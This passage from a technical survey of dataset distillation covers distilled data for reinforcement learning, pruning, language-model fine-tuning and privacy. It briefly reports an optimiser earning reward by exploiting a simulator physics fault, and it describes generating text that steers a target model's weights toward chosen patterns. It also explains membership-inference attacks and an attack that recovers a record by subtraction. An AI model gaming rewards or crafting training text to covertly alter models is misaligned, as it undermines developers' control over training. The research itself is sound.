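Combining the two synthetic sets averages 1.9 and 5.1, giving 3.5 instead of 3.6. One step then leaves 0.65 of the distance instead of 0.64, although each set was exact on its own. For two-to-one compression of quadratic losses, this error grows with the variance of the curvatures and with the square of the learning rate.

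This effect was small in practice. When Li and colleagues optimised synthetic sets to reproduce the endpoint of training, errors within the sets were more than ten times as large as the error from combining them. Distilling all the data jointly also gave better accuracy than combining two separate sets from the same dataset, where the curvatures are identical. A possible reason is that sets made separately contain some of the same information.

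In *Secure Federated Data Distillation* (2025), participants repeatedly improve one synthetic set held by a server. This avoids combining finished sets but brings back the repeated communication. A random real subset isn't a usable baseline for any of these methods, because participants would have to share raw data.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. Much of the computation goes into exploration, which every new agent has to repeat. Since there is no fixed dataset to compress, Lupu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviour Distillation*, search for a few synthetic pairs, each a state and the action to take in it. A new agent trains on these pairs as if they were labelled images, without entering the environment.

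Their method, HaDES, repeats four steps:

1. Make 2,048 copies of the current set, each with different random noise added.
2. Train a policy, the network that chooses the agent's actions, on each copy.
3. Run each policy in the environment and record its total reward.
4. Move the set towards the noise that led to high rewards.

This is an evolution strategy. If $S$ is the set, $\epsilon_i$ the noise for copy $i$, $\sigma$ its scale, $P$ the number of copies and $J$ the reward after training, the estimated gradient is

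$$\nabla_S J\approx\frac{1}{P\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{P}J(S+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

The calculation never differentiates through training, so the inner loop can run for hundreds of steps without the memory problems of metagradients.

Lupu and colleagues used 64 pairs for each of eight simulated robot tasks in Brax, such as making a one-legged robot hop, and 16 pairs for each of four simplified Atari games. They compared HaDES with applying evolution directly to the policy's weights. HaDES matched or beat direct evolution on all eight robot tasks with one fixed initialisation, and on six with random initialisations, which a reusable set requires. On the Atari games, the fixed version beat direct evolution on Breakout and matched it on Space Invaders and Freeway. HaDES narrowed the gap to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but did not close it.

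A set that is too small limits what the agent can learn. A humanoid robot trained on four pairs scored as low as 1,013, just above the 1,000 or so it would earn by standing still. On another task, where the robot had to stand up from the ground, HaDES earned very high rewards by exploiting a fault in the simulated physics to launch the robot into the air.

Sets made with random initialisations transferred much better to policies of other widths and to other training settings than sets made with a fixed initialisation. Lupu and colleagues plotted only the better half of the runs at each width, so the results show what a user could get after some tuning. They also merged the sets for pairs of tasks and trained one agent on each merged set. This did no worse than single-task training on the two humanoid tasks, but reached only about half the single-task score on Hopper and Halfcheetah.

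At the published speed, 2,000 rounds for Hopper with random initialisations take 3.5 hours on eight graphics cards, after which a new agent trains in seconds. The settings imply at least 4 billion simulated steps if each policy runs for 1,024 steps, compared with 50 million for each PPO agent. The set therefore saves simulated steps only after it has trained 80 or more agents. An easy task can require far fewer steps. In Such and colleagues' experiment on balancing a pole on a cart, training the generator took about as many simulated steps as training one agent.

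Wilhelm and Ventura (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets*, use metagradients to make sets meant to train an agent in a single gradient step. They made such sets for cart-pole, a group of robot tasks and four Atari games. With soft labels, the smallest possible set for $c$ actions has $\lceil c/2\rceil+1$ examples, or six for ten actions. On cart-pole, these minimal sets generally beat sets of 512 examples when the new agents resembled the proxy agents used in distillation, and did slightly worse when the new agents differed from them. Changing how the starting weights were drawn reduced performance more than changing the architecture.

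Lupu and colleagues did not compare their distilled sets with 64 states and actions recorded from a trained agent, which would be the closest equivalent of a real subset.

### Finding sparse subnetworks

Iterative magnitude pruning shrinks a network by repeatedly training it fully, removing the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero, and resetting the others to their starting values. Eight rounds remove 83% of the weights but require eight training runs, so pruning is a natural use for a distilled set, which takes less computation to train on.

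McDermott and Parhi (2025), in *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, ran these pruning rounds on distilled images and then trained the remaining subnetwork on real data. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ten distilled images per class gave about the same final accuracy as ordinary pruning, with 150 times fewer training points. Beyond about 40% sparsity, neither method matched the accuracy of the full network. On CIFAR-100, distilled images did worse than real ones, and McDermott and Parhi conclude that the method cannot yet compete on accuracy alone.

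McDermott and Parhi also tested whether the subnetworks were *stable*, meaning that the order of the training data doesn't change which minimum they reach. They trained two copies of each subnetwork on real data in different orders, and counted it as stable if the loss didn't rise at points between the two sets of final weights. Pruning with distilled data produced stable subnetworks for a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-10 on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, whereas the full networks and those pruned with real data were unstable. In both successful cases, the distilled images had been optimised for the architecture being pruned.

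Stability helps further pruning because each round relies on weights from the previous round's minimum. On ImageNet subsets, eight rounds with distilled data followed by ordinary pruning found subnetworks that could train from their original starting weights to full accuracy with a tenth as many parameters as previously possible. The distilled rounds took negligible computation compared with one full training run, excluding the computation used to make the images. McDermott and Parhi did not test a random subset of the same size, so the stability could come from using very little data rather than from optimising the images.

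## Optimising text to change a language model

Methods for distilling images adjust pixels in small steps, such as brightening one by 1%, because a gradient only predicts the effect of a small change. An optimiser can't move the word "good" 1% of the way towards "excellent", so researchers distilling text either optimise the numbers that represent the words inside a model or train another model to write the words.

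### Embeddings, tokens or a generator

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's *embedding*. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to an embedding would affect the loss. But the changed embedding usually doesn't belong to any token. Trying every possible text is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different sequences of 20 tokens.

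The earliest methods for text left the optimised embeddings as they were. According to *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation*, a 2025 review by Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, these methods started with small convolutional and recurrent classifiers. Researchers later extended them to BERT, a widely used language model that predates today's chatbots, by also optimising labels for its attention, which is how much it draws on each token when processing another. People can't read such data, and it works only with models that have the same embedding table.

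Rounding each embedding to the nearest token makes the data portable to other models but can destroy its intended effect. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the vocabulary has tokens at 0 and 3, and two tokens have the right effect on the model when their embeddings add up to 2.8. An optimiser that treats both alike sets each to 1.4. Rounding them separately gives 0 and 0, which add up to 0, although 0 and 3 would have come close to the required sum. With real models, rounding typically produces a string of unrelated words.

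Another solution is to optimise the weights of a text generator, which can change smoothly, unlike words. The review describes a 2024 method by Maekawa and colleagues in which GPT-2 first learns to write texts like those in the real dataset. The program then adjusts GPT-2's weights so that its texts produce gradients in BERT similar to those of the real data. Finally, GPT-2 writes up to 100 times as many texts as needed, and a coreset method picks the best. The chosen texts trained classifiers better than real texts picked by coreset methods. Another 2024 method clusters the embeddings of whole texts and uses a separate model to turn representative points back into words, without feedback from training.

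UniDetox, also from the review, is unusual because it aims to change how a language model writes. It starts with a language model and a copy fine-tuned on toxic text, and generates text to which the original assigns a much higher probability than the copy does. Fine-tuning on text generated with a version of GPT-2 also made larger models from three other families less toxic. The method does not differentiate through training, although its developers argue that it implicitly matches gradients.

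Most other research on text is about classification. Ogawa and colleagues found no method that used a model with more than 1.5 billion parameters to make the data, and no standard set of benchmarks. They also found no real-world examples that counted all the resources used for distillation.

### Matching gradients with readable text

*Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient matching to a language model with over a billion parameters and kept the text readable. Its method, GRADMM, looks for texts whose gradient points in the same direction as the real data's. Every embedding must belong to a token, and the text must have low *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model.

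Image methods compare gradients at many random starting weights and along whole training runs. GRADMM compares them only at the weights of the pretrained model, because fine-tuning starts from those weights and doesn't move far from them. If the two gradients differ by at most $\epsilon$ at the start, each changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, and fine-tuning moves the weights by at most $\delta$, then the gradients never differ by more than

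$$\epsilon+2\beta\delta$$

In the one-weight gradient-matching example, the two points' gradients are equal at a weight of 0. At a weight of 1.5 they differ by 1.125, where the formula allows a difference of 3. This mismatch does little harm if training stops early.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning on the synthetic text produces a model close to one fine-tuned on the real data. The proof assumes that the full gradients nearly match in both length and direction. But GRADMM compares only their directions, and only for the model's last layer, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the texts it generates.

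To combine free optimisation with the limits on tokens, GRADMM keeps two versions of every text. $X$ contains embeddings that can take any value, while $Z$ contains only embeddings of real tokens. A third quantity, $\Lambda$, accumulates the differences between them. With $f$ for the mismatch between gradients, $P$ for the replacement of embeddings with real tokens, and $\rho$ for how strongly the method pulls the two versions together, each round makes three updates:

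$$X\leftarrow\arg\min_X\; f(X)+\frac{\rho}{2}\Big\|X-Z+\frac{\Lambda}{\rho}\Big\|^2$$

$$Z\leftarrow P\Big(X+\frac{\Lambda}{\rho}\Big),\qquad \Lambda\leftarrow\Lambda+\rho\,(X-Z)$$

The first update takes 50 optimisation steps to improve the gradient match while keeping the embeddings close to those of the current tokens. The second chooses new tokens from left to right. At each position, the language model lists the 200 most probable next tokens, and the program picks the one whose embedding is closest to the optimised embedding. The third update strengthens the pull between the two versions wherever they still differ. After 30 rounds of these updates, the program has a readable text.

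Choosing tokens for fluency can worsen the gradient match or turn a positive review into a negative one, so the last stage filters the texts. For SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, GRADMM made 200 texts, and training on them gave 88.1% accuracy. The filter first removed texts that a language model assigned to the wrong category, which left 169. It then kept the 100 with the best gradient match and balanced the quality of the match between categories, which left 68. Training on these 68 gave 90.0% accuracy. One of GRADMM's negative reviews begins "Terribly bad and boring to me as a person who values quality content".

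Fluency improved accuracy as well as readability. When the program chose the nearest token from the whole vocabulary, the texts became strings of unrelated words and accuracy fell to 80.8%. Using only the last layer's gradient cut the time on one graphics card from 4.6 hours to 2 hours and memory use from 44.6 to 17.3 gigabytes, with slightly higher accuracy than the full gradient.

### How GRADMM compares with real and prompted text

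Nguyen and colleagues used Phi, a small language model from Microsoft, both to make the texts and as the main final model. They fine-tuned it for 200 steps, tested it every 50 steps, and reported the best test accuracy, which somewhat inflates all the scores. In the table, "prompted" means a language model wrote examples of each category without seeing any real ones. The other two datasets are tweets labelled by emotion and film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes.

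| Dataset and number of texts | GRADMM | Prompted | Herding | K-Center | Random real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 5 | 87.0% | 73.2% | 68.0% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| SST-2, 100 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| Tweet emotions, 5 | 84.2% | 78.1% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Tweet emotions, 100 | 86.4% | 84.8% | 86.1% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 5 | 82.6% | 72.7% | 73.4% | 61.5% | 73.7% |
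| Rotten Tomatoes, 100 | 85.2% | 82.2% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 84.3% |

GRADMM was 6 to 10 points ahead of the best alternative with five texts, but less than one point ahead with 100. A thousand random real texts did better than any of these sets, most clearly on tweet emotions, where they gave 96.3%.

So few texts are enough partly because the tasks are simple. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training*, a follow-up to GRADMM, notes that the real data's gradient lies in a few directions related to the categories, so a handful of synthetic examples can reproduce it closely. A task that requires long answers would have a more complicated gradient.

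GRADMM can also expand a very small dataset. From five real examples, it generated 100 synthetic ones, and training on these beat training on the original five by 28.5 points on tweet emotions and 32.4 on Rotten Tomatoes. For SST-2, the paper gives the gain as 8.6 points in one place and 18.6 in another. But five real examples are a weak baseline. Fine-tuning Phi on five random SST-2 reviews left it at 53.6%, below its 69.6% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 reviews generated by prompting, which required no real examples, gave 88.0%.

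Because the texts consist of ordinary tokens, any language model can train on them. Nguyen and colleagues used sets of 20 texts made with Phi to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B, two models of similar size from Meta. The table shows GRADMM's lead, in percentage points, over fine-tuning on 20 random real texts.

| Final model | SST-2 | Tweet emotions | Rotten Tomatoes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
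| Phi (also the proxy) | 2.0 | 13.6 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | −1.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The other models still performed well when trained on the texts, with accuracies between 78.5% and 89.4%. But most of the advantage over random real texts disappeared when the final model was not the proxy. The exact averages are uncertain because there were only three datasets and no estimate of the variation between runs.

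### Choosing among existing texts

A program can avoid the problem of discrete tokens by leaving the texts alone and optimising how much each one counts in training. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a language model to score texts in this way. For a batch of texts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with scores $s(x_i)$, the weight of each text in the training loss is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_j)}}$$

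A proxy model takes a few training steps with these weights, and the outer loop measures its loss on other texts from the same dataset. The metagradient then passes through the training steps and the weights to the scoring model. Calian and colleagues used eight proxies with 400 million parameters each. Backpropagating through two training steps worked about as well as through eight.

Once trained, DataRater filters each batch by removing the lowest-scoring texts. The best share to remove was 75% for the Pile, a large, lightly filtered collection of text, and 50% for a lightly filtered version of the web-text dataset C4. It was only 10% for the standard version of C4, which was already heavily filtered.

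On the lower-quality datasets, billion-parameter models trained on filtered text matched the performance of ordinary training with up to 46.6% less computation. This figure accounts for the computation used to score the texts but not for that used to train DataRater, which was 58.4% of an ordinary training run for a billion-parameter model. Even at the maximum saving, the total computation saved exceeds that used to train DataRater only after the second model. On standard C4 the gains were small, and by some measures the models trained on filtered text never matched the ordinary ones.

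The same DataRater worked for models of different sizes. Across three datasets, four sizes from 50 million to a billion parameters, and seven measures, filtering with it improved 73 of 84 results. This is probably because much of the text it rejects would be of little use to any model trained mainly on English prose. It gave low scores to text with broken character encodings, scanning errors, long tables of numbers and private encryption keys. Like the weighting rule by Driss and colleagues, DataRater scores a text by its content, but it can only choose from texts that already exist.

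### Why one reward per dataset is too expensive

Reinforcement learning can train a generator even when nobody can differentiate through its outputs. Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker (2018), in *Learning to Simulate*, used it to adjust a simulator of traffic scenes. Their program proposes settings, such as the probability of cars on the road and the weather. The simulator renders a set of images with those settings, a fresh or partly trained vision model trains on the images, and its accuracy on validation images becomes the reward. If $\psi_k$ is the $k$th group of settings, $R_k$ its reward, $b$ a running average of earlier rewards, and $\pi_\omega$ the distribution from which the program draws the settings, the program changes $\omega$ in the direction

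$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_k-b)\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(\psi_k)$$

This makes settings that led to above-average rewards more likely. On a task of counting cars, the program found settings that were as good for training a model as the ones used to generate the test images.

The method is practical for a simulator with a modest number of settings, but a language model that writes training data makes a separate choice for every token of every text. A single reward for the whole dataset doesn't show which texts helped. If a dataset contains 98,304 texts and each independently raises or lowers the final score by one unit, the total varies by about 313 units from one dataset to the next, which hides the effect of any single text. Measuring that effect reliably would take on the order of 100,000 training runs. Thrush and colleagues estimate that rewarding whole datasets could take thousands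 of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model.

### A reward for each text

The Dataset Policy Gradient, the method with which Thrush and colleagues made the QR code described earlier, gets a separate reward for every text from one training run. It repeats these steps:

1. The generator rephrases a batch of Wikipedia articles, with four versions of each.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on the texts. Each text's loss has a weight $w_i$, which is always 1 and so has no effect on the training.
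3. The program scores the trained model and uses REPLAY to calculate the metagradient of the score with respect to every weight.
4. Each text's metagradient becomes its reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO compares the versions of the same article and makes the generator more likely to write texts like the better ones.

The target model is the proxy here. The metagradient for $w_i$ measures how the final score would change if text $i$ were given slightly more weight. The program does not need to differentiate with respect to the words.

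The one-weight model shows how a single run can give each example a different reward. The model starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and takes one step on the sum of the losses for two examples, $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on these losses, the step moves the model to $\theta = 0.5\,(2w_1-w_2)$, which is 0.5 when both weights are 1. Suppose the score is $-\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 3$. The score for the whole dataset is then −3.125, which does not show how either example affected the result. The metagradients are 2.5 for the first example and −1.25 for the second. With these as rewards, the generator learns to write more examples like the first.

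### The surrogate objective

Ideally, the generator's weights $\omega$ would maximise the expected score of a model trained on its texts:

$$F(\omega)=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_\omega}\big[\phi(A(D))\big]$$

Here $\pi_\omega(x)$ is the probability that the generator writes text $x$, $D$ is a dataset of its texts, and $A$ and $\phi$ are again the training algorithm and the scoring function. The direct way to estimate the gradient of $F$ uses one reward per dataset. The Dataset Policy Gradient replaces $F$ with a *surrogate*, a similar objective whose gradient takes less computation to estimate. It keeps the texts that the current generator $p$ has written and represents a change in the generator by changing their weights:

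$$F'(\omega,p)=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim p}\big[\phi(A(w,D))\big],\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_\omega(x_i)}{p(x_i)}$$

If a changed generator would write a certain text 10% more often, the surrogate gives that text a weight of 1.1. At the current generator all the weights are 1, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\omega F'=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(x_i)\Big]$$

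This is the usual formula for reinforcement learning, with the metagradient $\partial\phi/\partial w_i$ as the reward for text $i$.

Generating a text more often and giving it more weight push the model in the same direction on average, but with different amounts of random variation. Suppose half of the generator's texts have a gradient of 1 and the rest have a gradient of 0. If the share of the first group rises to 55%, the average gradient and the average squared gradient are both 0.55. If the share stays at half but those texts get a weight of 1.1, the average gradient is again 0.55, but the average squared gradient is 0.605.

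Thrush and colleagues prove a limit on the error this causes. For $T$ steps of plain gradient descent with batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$, the difference between the gradients of $F$ and $F'$ is at most of the order of

$$\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\eta T}$$

The surrogate is therefore most accurate with large batches, a low learning rate and not too many steps. The theorem also assumes that the training loss is smooth and convex, so two slightly different runs can't end up in separate valleys. It requires the generator's probabilities and the final score to change smoothly too. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and the experiments used Adam and GRPO instead of the simpler algorithms in the theorem. The proof explains why the method might work, but the evidence that it does is experimental.

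### Patterns in the weights of GPT-2

In all the experiments, the generator started as Llama 3.2 Instruct with a billion parameters, and its instructions only asked it to rephrase an article. For the QR code, each weight in the 21-by-21 patch of GPT-2's output layer had to rise or fall during training, depending on the colour of the corresponding square. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in weight $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, the loss to minimise was the average over the 441 weights of

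$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-20\,Y_j\Delta_j}\big)$$

In each of 200 rounds, the generator wrote 98,304 texts and GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps. That comes to almost 20 million texts. Training GPT-2 on the final generator's texts produced a scannable code. Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of its cost and did not separately test the generator on new articles.

More careful tests used a smaller image, the number 67 in a patch of 6 by 7 weights, and checked the results with articles the generator had not seen. With metagradients through all 96 training steps, the generator came close to a perfect image in the first run and produced one in the second, which used a different sample of articles. With metagradients through only one or eight steps, it never produced a perfect image, even though it saw the same total number of texts. In the last round, the successful generator's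 texts still read like normal rephrasings of the articles.

Another experiment rewarded texts that reduced the overall size of the weights in GPT-2's output layer. This again worked only with metagradients and Adam, and the reduction was small. In Thrush and colleagues' example, the text gradually turned into strings of unrelated words, names and symbols. The method does not require the text to stay readable, and its appearance depended on the target.

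### Changing the language

The remaining experiments used Llama 3.2 Instruct as both the generator and the target model, and calculated metagradients through a single training step. One goal was to lower the loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian passages from LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a story passage. The articles and instructions were in English and didn't mention translation. After up to 120 rounds, the generator had learned to write in the right language. In the Spanish experiment, it switched from encyclopedia entries to stories before it switched to Spanish.

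Thrush and colleagues also tried simpler rewards, such as a text's similarity to the LAMBADA passages or the probability that it was in the right language. None of them reliably produced text in the right language. When the reward was the probability that the text was Spanish, for example, the generator ended up repeating a few Spanish words.

In the last experiment, the target was a lower loss on a random 32-character identifier. The generator had never written it, and its instructions didn't contain it. In the published samples, the generator first wrote a string of zeros in the right format, then a string that shared most of its characters with the identifier, and then the full identifier followed by an unrelated mathematics exercise. Partial matches apparently earned enough reward to guide the generator.

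| Target | Target model | Main result | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR code | GPT-2 | Scannable code in one run | Weights |
| Image of "67" | GPT-2 | Perfect image in the second run | Weights |
| Smaller weights | GPT-2 | Small reduction | Weights |
| Another language | Llama 3.2 Instruct | Generator changes language; target model predicts that language better | Behaviour of both models |
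| Identifier | Llama 3.2 Instruct | Generator writes the identifier | Behaviour of the generator |

The first three results show that text can control specific weights very precisely, but they don't show that these changes affect what GPT-2 writes. The identifier experiment tested what the generator wrote, not whether the target model would write the identifier after training. Only the language experiment measured a change in how the trained target model handles text.

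### Adam and a second model

Plain gradient descent failed in the main tests even though Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for each task. With a single step of plain gradient descent, a text's reward depends only on how well its gradient lines up with the direction that improves the score. Adam's first step moves most weights by about the same distance, so an extra text most affects the weights where the other texts' gradients nearly cancel out. A reward calculated for plain gradient descent omits this effect.

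The failure is less clear-cut in a longer test. Thrush and colleagues used Adam to train two models on ten million tokens of each generator's text, far more than in the single step they had optimised the text for. The models were the target, Llama 3.2 Instruct, and Llama 3.2 Base, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The table shows their perplexity on new LAMBADA passages, where lower is better.

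| Training text | Instruct, German | Instruct, Spanish | Base, German | Base, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 93.1 | 163.0 |
| From the original generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 89.5 | 144.8 |
| Optimised with plain gradient descent | 98.7 | 53.6 | 61.3 | 33.6 |
| Optimised with Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 35.0 | 20.2 |
| Real LAMBADA passages | 43.8 | 17.9 | 30.4 | 14.3 |

The texts optimised with plain gradient descent were in the wrong language but still lowered perplexity considerably. This may be because their style became closer to that of LAMBADA's stories, but the researchers did not establish the reason. The texts optimised with Adam worked better, and real passages worked best.

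The improvement in Llama 3.2 Base is the only evidence of transfer to a model other than the target. It is an easy test, because the two versions of Llama share an architecture and vocabulary, and Spanish stories would probably help most language models predict Spanish stories. Thrush and colleagues did not train a second model on the texts used to draw images in GPT-2's weights. The effect of those texts is much more likely to depend on the particular model, because the images exist only at chosen positions in GPT-2's output layer.

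## Whether distilled data protects privacy

A hospital that cannot share its patients' scans might instead share a distilled set made from them, with a few synthetic images that look like noise replacing thousands of records. Whether this protects patients involves three separate questions: whether somebody can see a patient's record in the released images, whether somebody can work out that a particular patient was in the original dataset, and whether there is a limit on what any attacker could learn, however much that attacker already knows. The intuition that such images could not identify anybody fails to separate these questions.

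Whether real records are visible depends on the method. RDED stitches together pieces of real photographs, which remain visible in its sets. Other methods optimise every pixel but start from real images. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) analyses this case for a simplified form of distribution matching, in which the features are linear in the pixels. The optimiser adds the same shift to every synthetic image so that their average equals the average of the real ones. In a large set the two averages are nearly equal from the start, so the shift is small and each released image is almost a copy of a real record. Starting from random noise avoids this. When Dong and colleagues distilled a set of face photographs, starting from noise, and looked for the real photographs most similar to the results, the matches shared the outline of the face but not details such as the eyes.

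Unrecognisable images can still hold exact information about the records they were made from. Suppose the distilled set for one category is a single image, the exact average of 5,000 records. The image resembles nobody, but someone who already has 4,999 of the records can multiply it by 5,000, subtract those records, and recover the last one pixel for pixel.

### Membership inference and differential privacy

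A *membership inference* attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a training set. Being in the dataset can itself be sensitive, for example if everybody in it has the same disease. The simplest attack measures a model's loss on the record, because models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on. The stronger likelihood ratio attack trains many *shadow models*, half with the record and half without, and checks which half the target model's output resembles more. Researchers often report an attack's *advantage*, which is twice the amount by which its success rate exceeds 50%, so guessing gives 0% and a perfect attack gives 100%.

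A failed attack shows only that one attack failed. *Differential privacy* limits all of them. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, often $10^{-5}$. Ignoring $\delta$, if $\epsilon=1$, a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that somebody is in the dataset can then become at most 73% sure. With $\epsilon=0.1$ the limit is 52.5%, and with $\epsilon=10$ it is 99.995%, which gives almost no protection. These limits hold even for an attacker who has all the other records.

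### The claim that privacy comes free

Dong and colleagues argued that distillation, as a by-product, helps hide whether a particular record was in the original data. Their theorem compares models trained on two distilled sets, one made from $n$ records and the other from the same records with one removed. The removed record must not be among the images used to start the distillation. If each set has $m$ synthetic images, the difference between the two distributions of trained weights is at most of the order of $m/n$.

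The reasoning is that one record moves the average of the data by an amount of order $1/n$. Each of the $m$ synthetic images moves by the same amount, so the total training loss changes by an amount of order $m/n$. To get from the loss to the weights, Dong and colleagues assumed that training on images $s_1,\dots,s_m$ produces the weights $\theta$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,s_i)\Big)$$

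A small change in the loss then changes the probabilities only slightly. The proof also assumes linear features, an optimiser that reaches the minimum, bounded data and a loss that changes gradually with the image. But Dong and colleagues argue that the result extends to non-linear networks.

The experiments used half of a dataset for distillation and kept the other half as non-members. The table gives the advantage of the loss-based attack on CIFAR-10 models, for synthetic sets 1% as large as the data. The middle column shows how well the attack picks out the records used as starting images when the synthetic sets start from real images. The last column shows how well it tells members from non-members when the sets start from noise.

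| Training data | Real start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92.8% | – |
| Distribution matching | 64.2% | 1.1% |
| Gradient matching with augmentation | 56.6% | 1.3% |
| KIP | 51.4% | 0.3% |
| Pictures from an image generator | – | −0.6% |

The likelihood ratio attack also did little better than guessing on sets that started from noise. Dong and colleagues used its results to calculate an "empirical" $\epsilon$ of 2.3 for distribution matching. Distribution matching gave 85.1% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, compared with 70.9% for a differentially private generator at $\epsilon=10$.

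The last row of the table shows that models trained on the generator's pictures also passed the test, yet Dong and colleagues report that the pictures themselves can reveal who was in the generator's training data. This is a reason for caution because both attacks examined only the trained model, while anyone who downloads a distilled set also has the images. They can train a model on the set, so the set reveals at least as much as the model does.

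### The reply

*Privacy for Free* won an outstanding paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A few months later, *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) disputed nearly all of the earlier paper's claims.

Carlini and colleagues first corrected the comparison with real photographs. The 92.8% came from a test on the 1% of records used in training and an equal number of unused records. The 1.06% for distribution matching came from a test on members and non-members of the whole dataset. When they tested the random photographs the second way, the advantage was only 1.6%, because no attack can recognise the 99% of members that training never used. They put the highest possible figure at 2%. Distribution matching was therefore not significantly more private than keeping a random 1% of the records and discarding the rest. An average is also a poor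 measure of privacy, because it can be low for a random subset even though the few people whose records are kept are exposed.

Carlini and colleagues next compared distribution matching with DP-SGD, the standard way to train a private model, which limits each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. Distribution matching gave 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no privacy guarantee. DP-SGD gave 61% at $\epsilon=8$ with the same network, and earlier papers had reached 64% and 66% at $\epsilon=2$. These results are strong evidence against the claim that distillation gives privacy for free. However, DP-SGD produces one private model, and Dong and colleagues wanted a dataset that others could reuse.

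Another problem was that an attack's success gives only a lower bound on the true $\epsilon$, whereas Dong and colleagues had presented the empirical $\epsilon$ as an upper bound on the risk. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this with two altered versions of CIFAR-10 that differed by one record. One had a single image in the first category and the other had two. From a classifier trained on the distilled images, an attacker could tell every time which version had been distilled. The original CIFAR-10 has no category that small, but a medical dataset might contain only one or two patients with a rare condition.

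The theorem assumes a distribution of weights that is itself a well-known differentially private mechanism, so the assumption already supplies the privacy. The simplified algorithm starts from noise and only moves it to the average of the data, which could not train a useful classifier. If the images are released, somebody with all but one of the real records could recover the missing one by subtraction, because in this simplified setting the images have the same average as the real data.

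The original claim is still partly supported. Models trained on sets distilled from noise resisted two standard attacks on average, and they are more accurate than models trained on equally few random photographs. But this resistance to attacks may not hold in general. *DP-GENG* (2025) reports an attack on ordinary distribution matching that correctly identified 0.82% of CIFAR-10 members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members, eight times the rate expected from guessing. A different choice of starting images could explain why the results differ.

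### Clipping and noise

A real guarantee requires a limit on what each record can contribute, and enough noise to hide that contribution. Zheng, Dasu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation*, describe how this works for methods that match average features or gradients:

1. Draw a random batch of real records and calculate the features or gradient $v$ of each one.
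2. Shorten any $v$ that is longer than a fixed length $K$.
3. Add up the results, divide by a fixed number, and add random noise to every coordinate.
4. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.
5. Adjust the synthetic images to match the noisy average.

The second step, *clipping*, replaces $v$ with

$$v\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{K}{\|v\|}\Big)$$

Suppose $K=1$ and four records have the features $(0.6,0)$, $(0,0.8)$, $(-0.3,0.4)$ and $(3,4)$. The last has a length of 5, so clipping shortens it to $(0.6,0.8)$. Dividing the sum by four gives $(0.225,0.5)$. Without the last record, and still dividing by four, the result is $(0.075,0.3)$. The two results are 0.25 apart, which is the most that any one record can add. Without clipping, the same record would have moved the average by 1.25, and a longer one would have moved it further.

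If $\Delta$ is the furthest that one record can move the average, a standard choice for the noise, valid for $\epsilon$ up to 1, is a bell curve with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

For the four records, with $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise is 1.21, more than twice the length of the average it is added to. With 5,000 records, $\Delta$ falls to 0.0002 and the noise to about 0.001. A single private average therefore loses little accuracy in a large category but is useless in a very small one.

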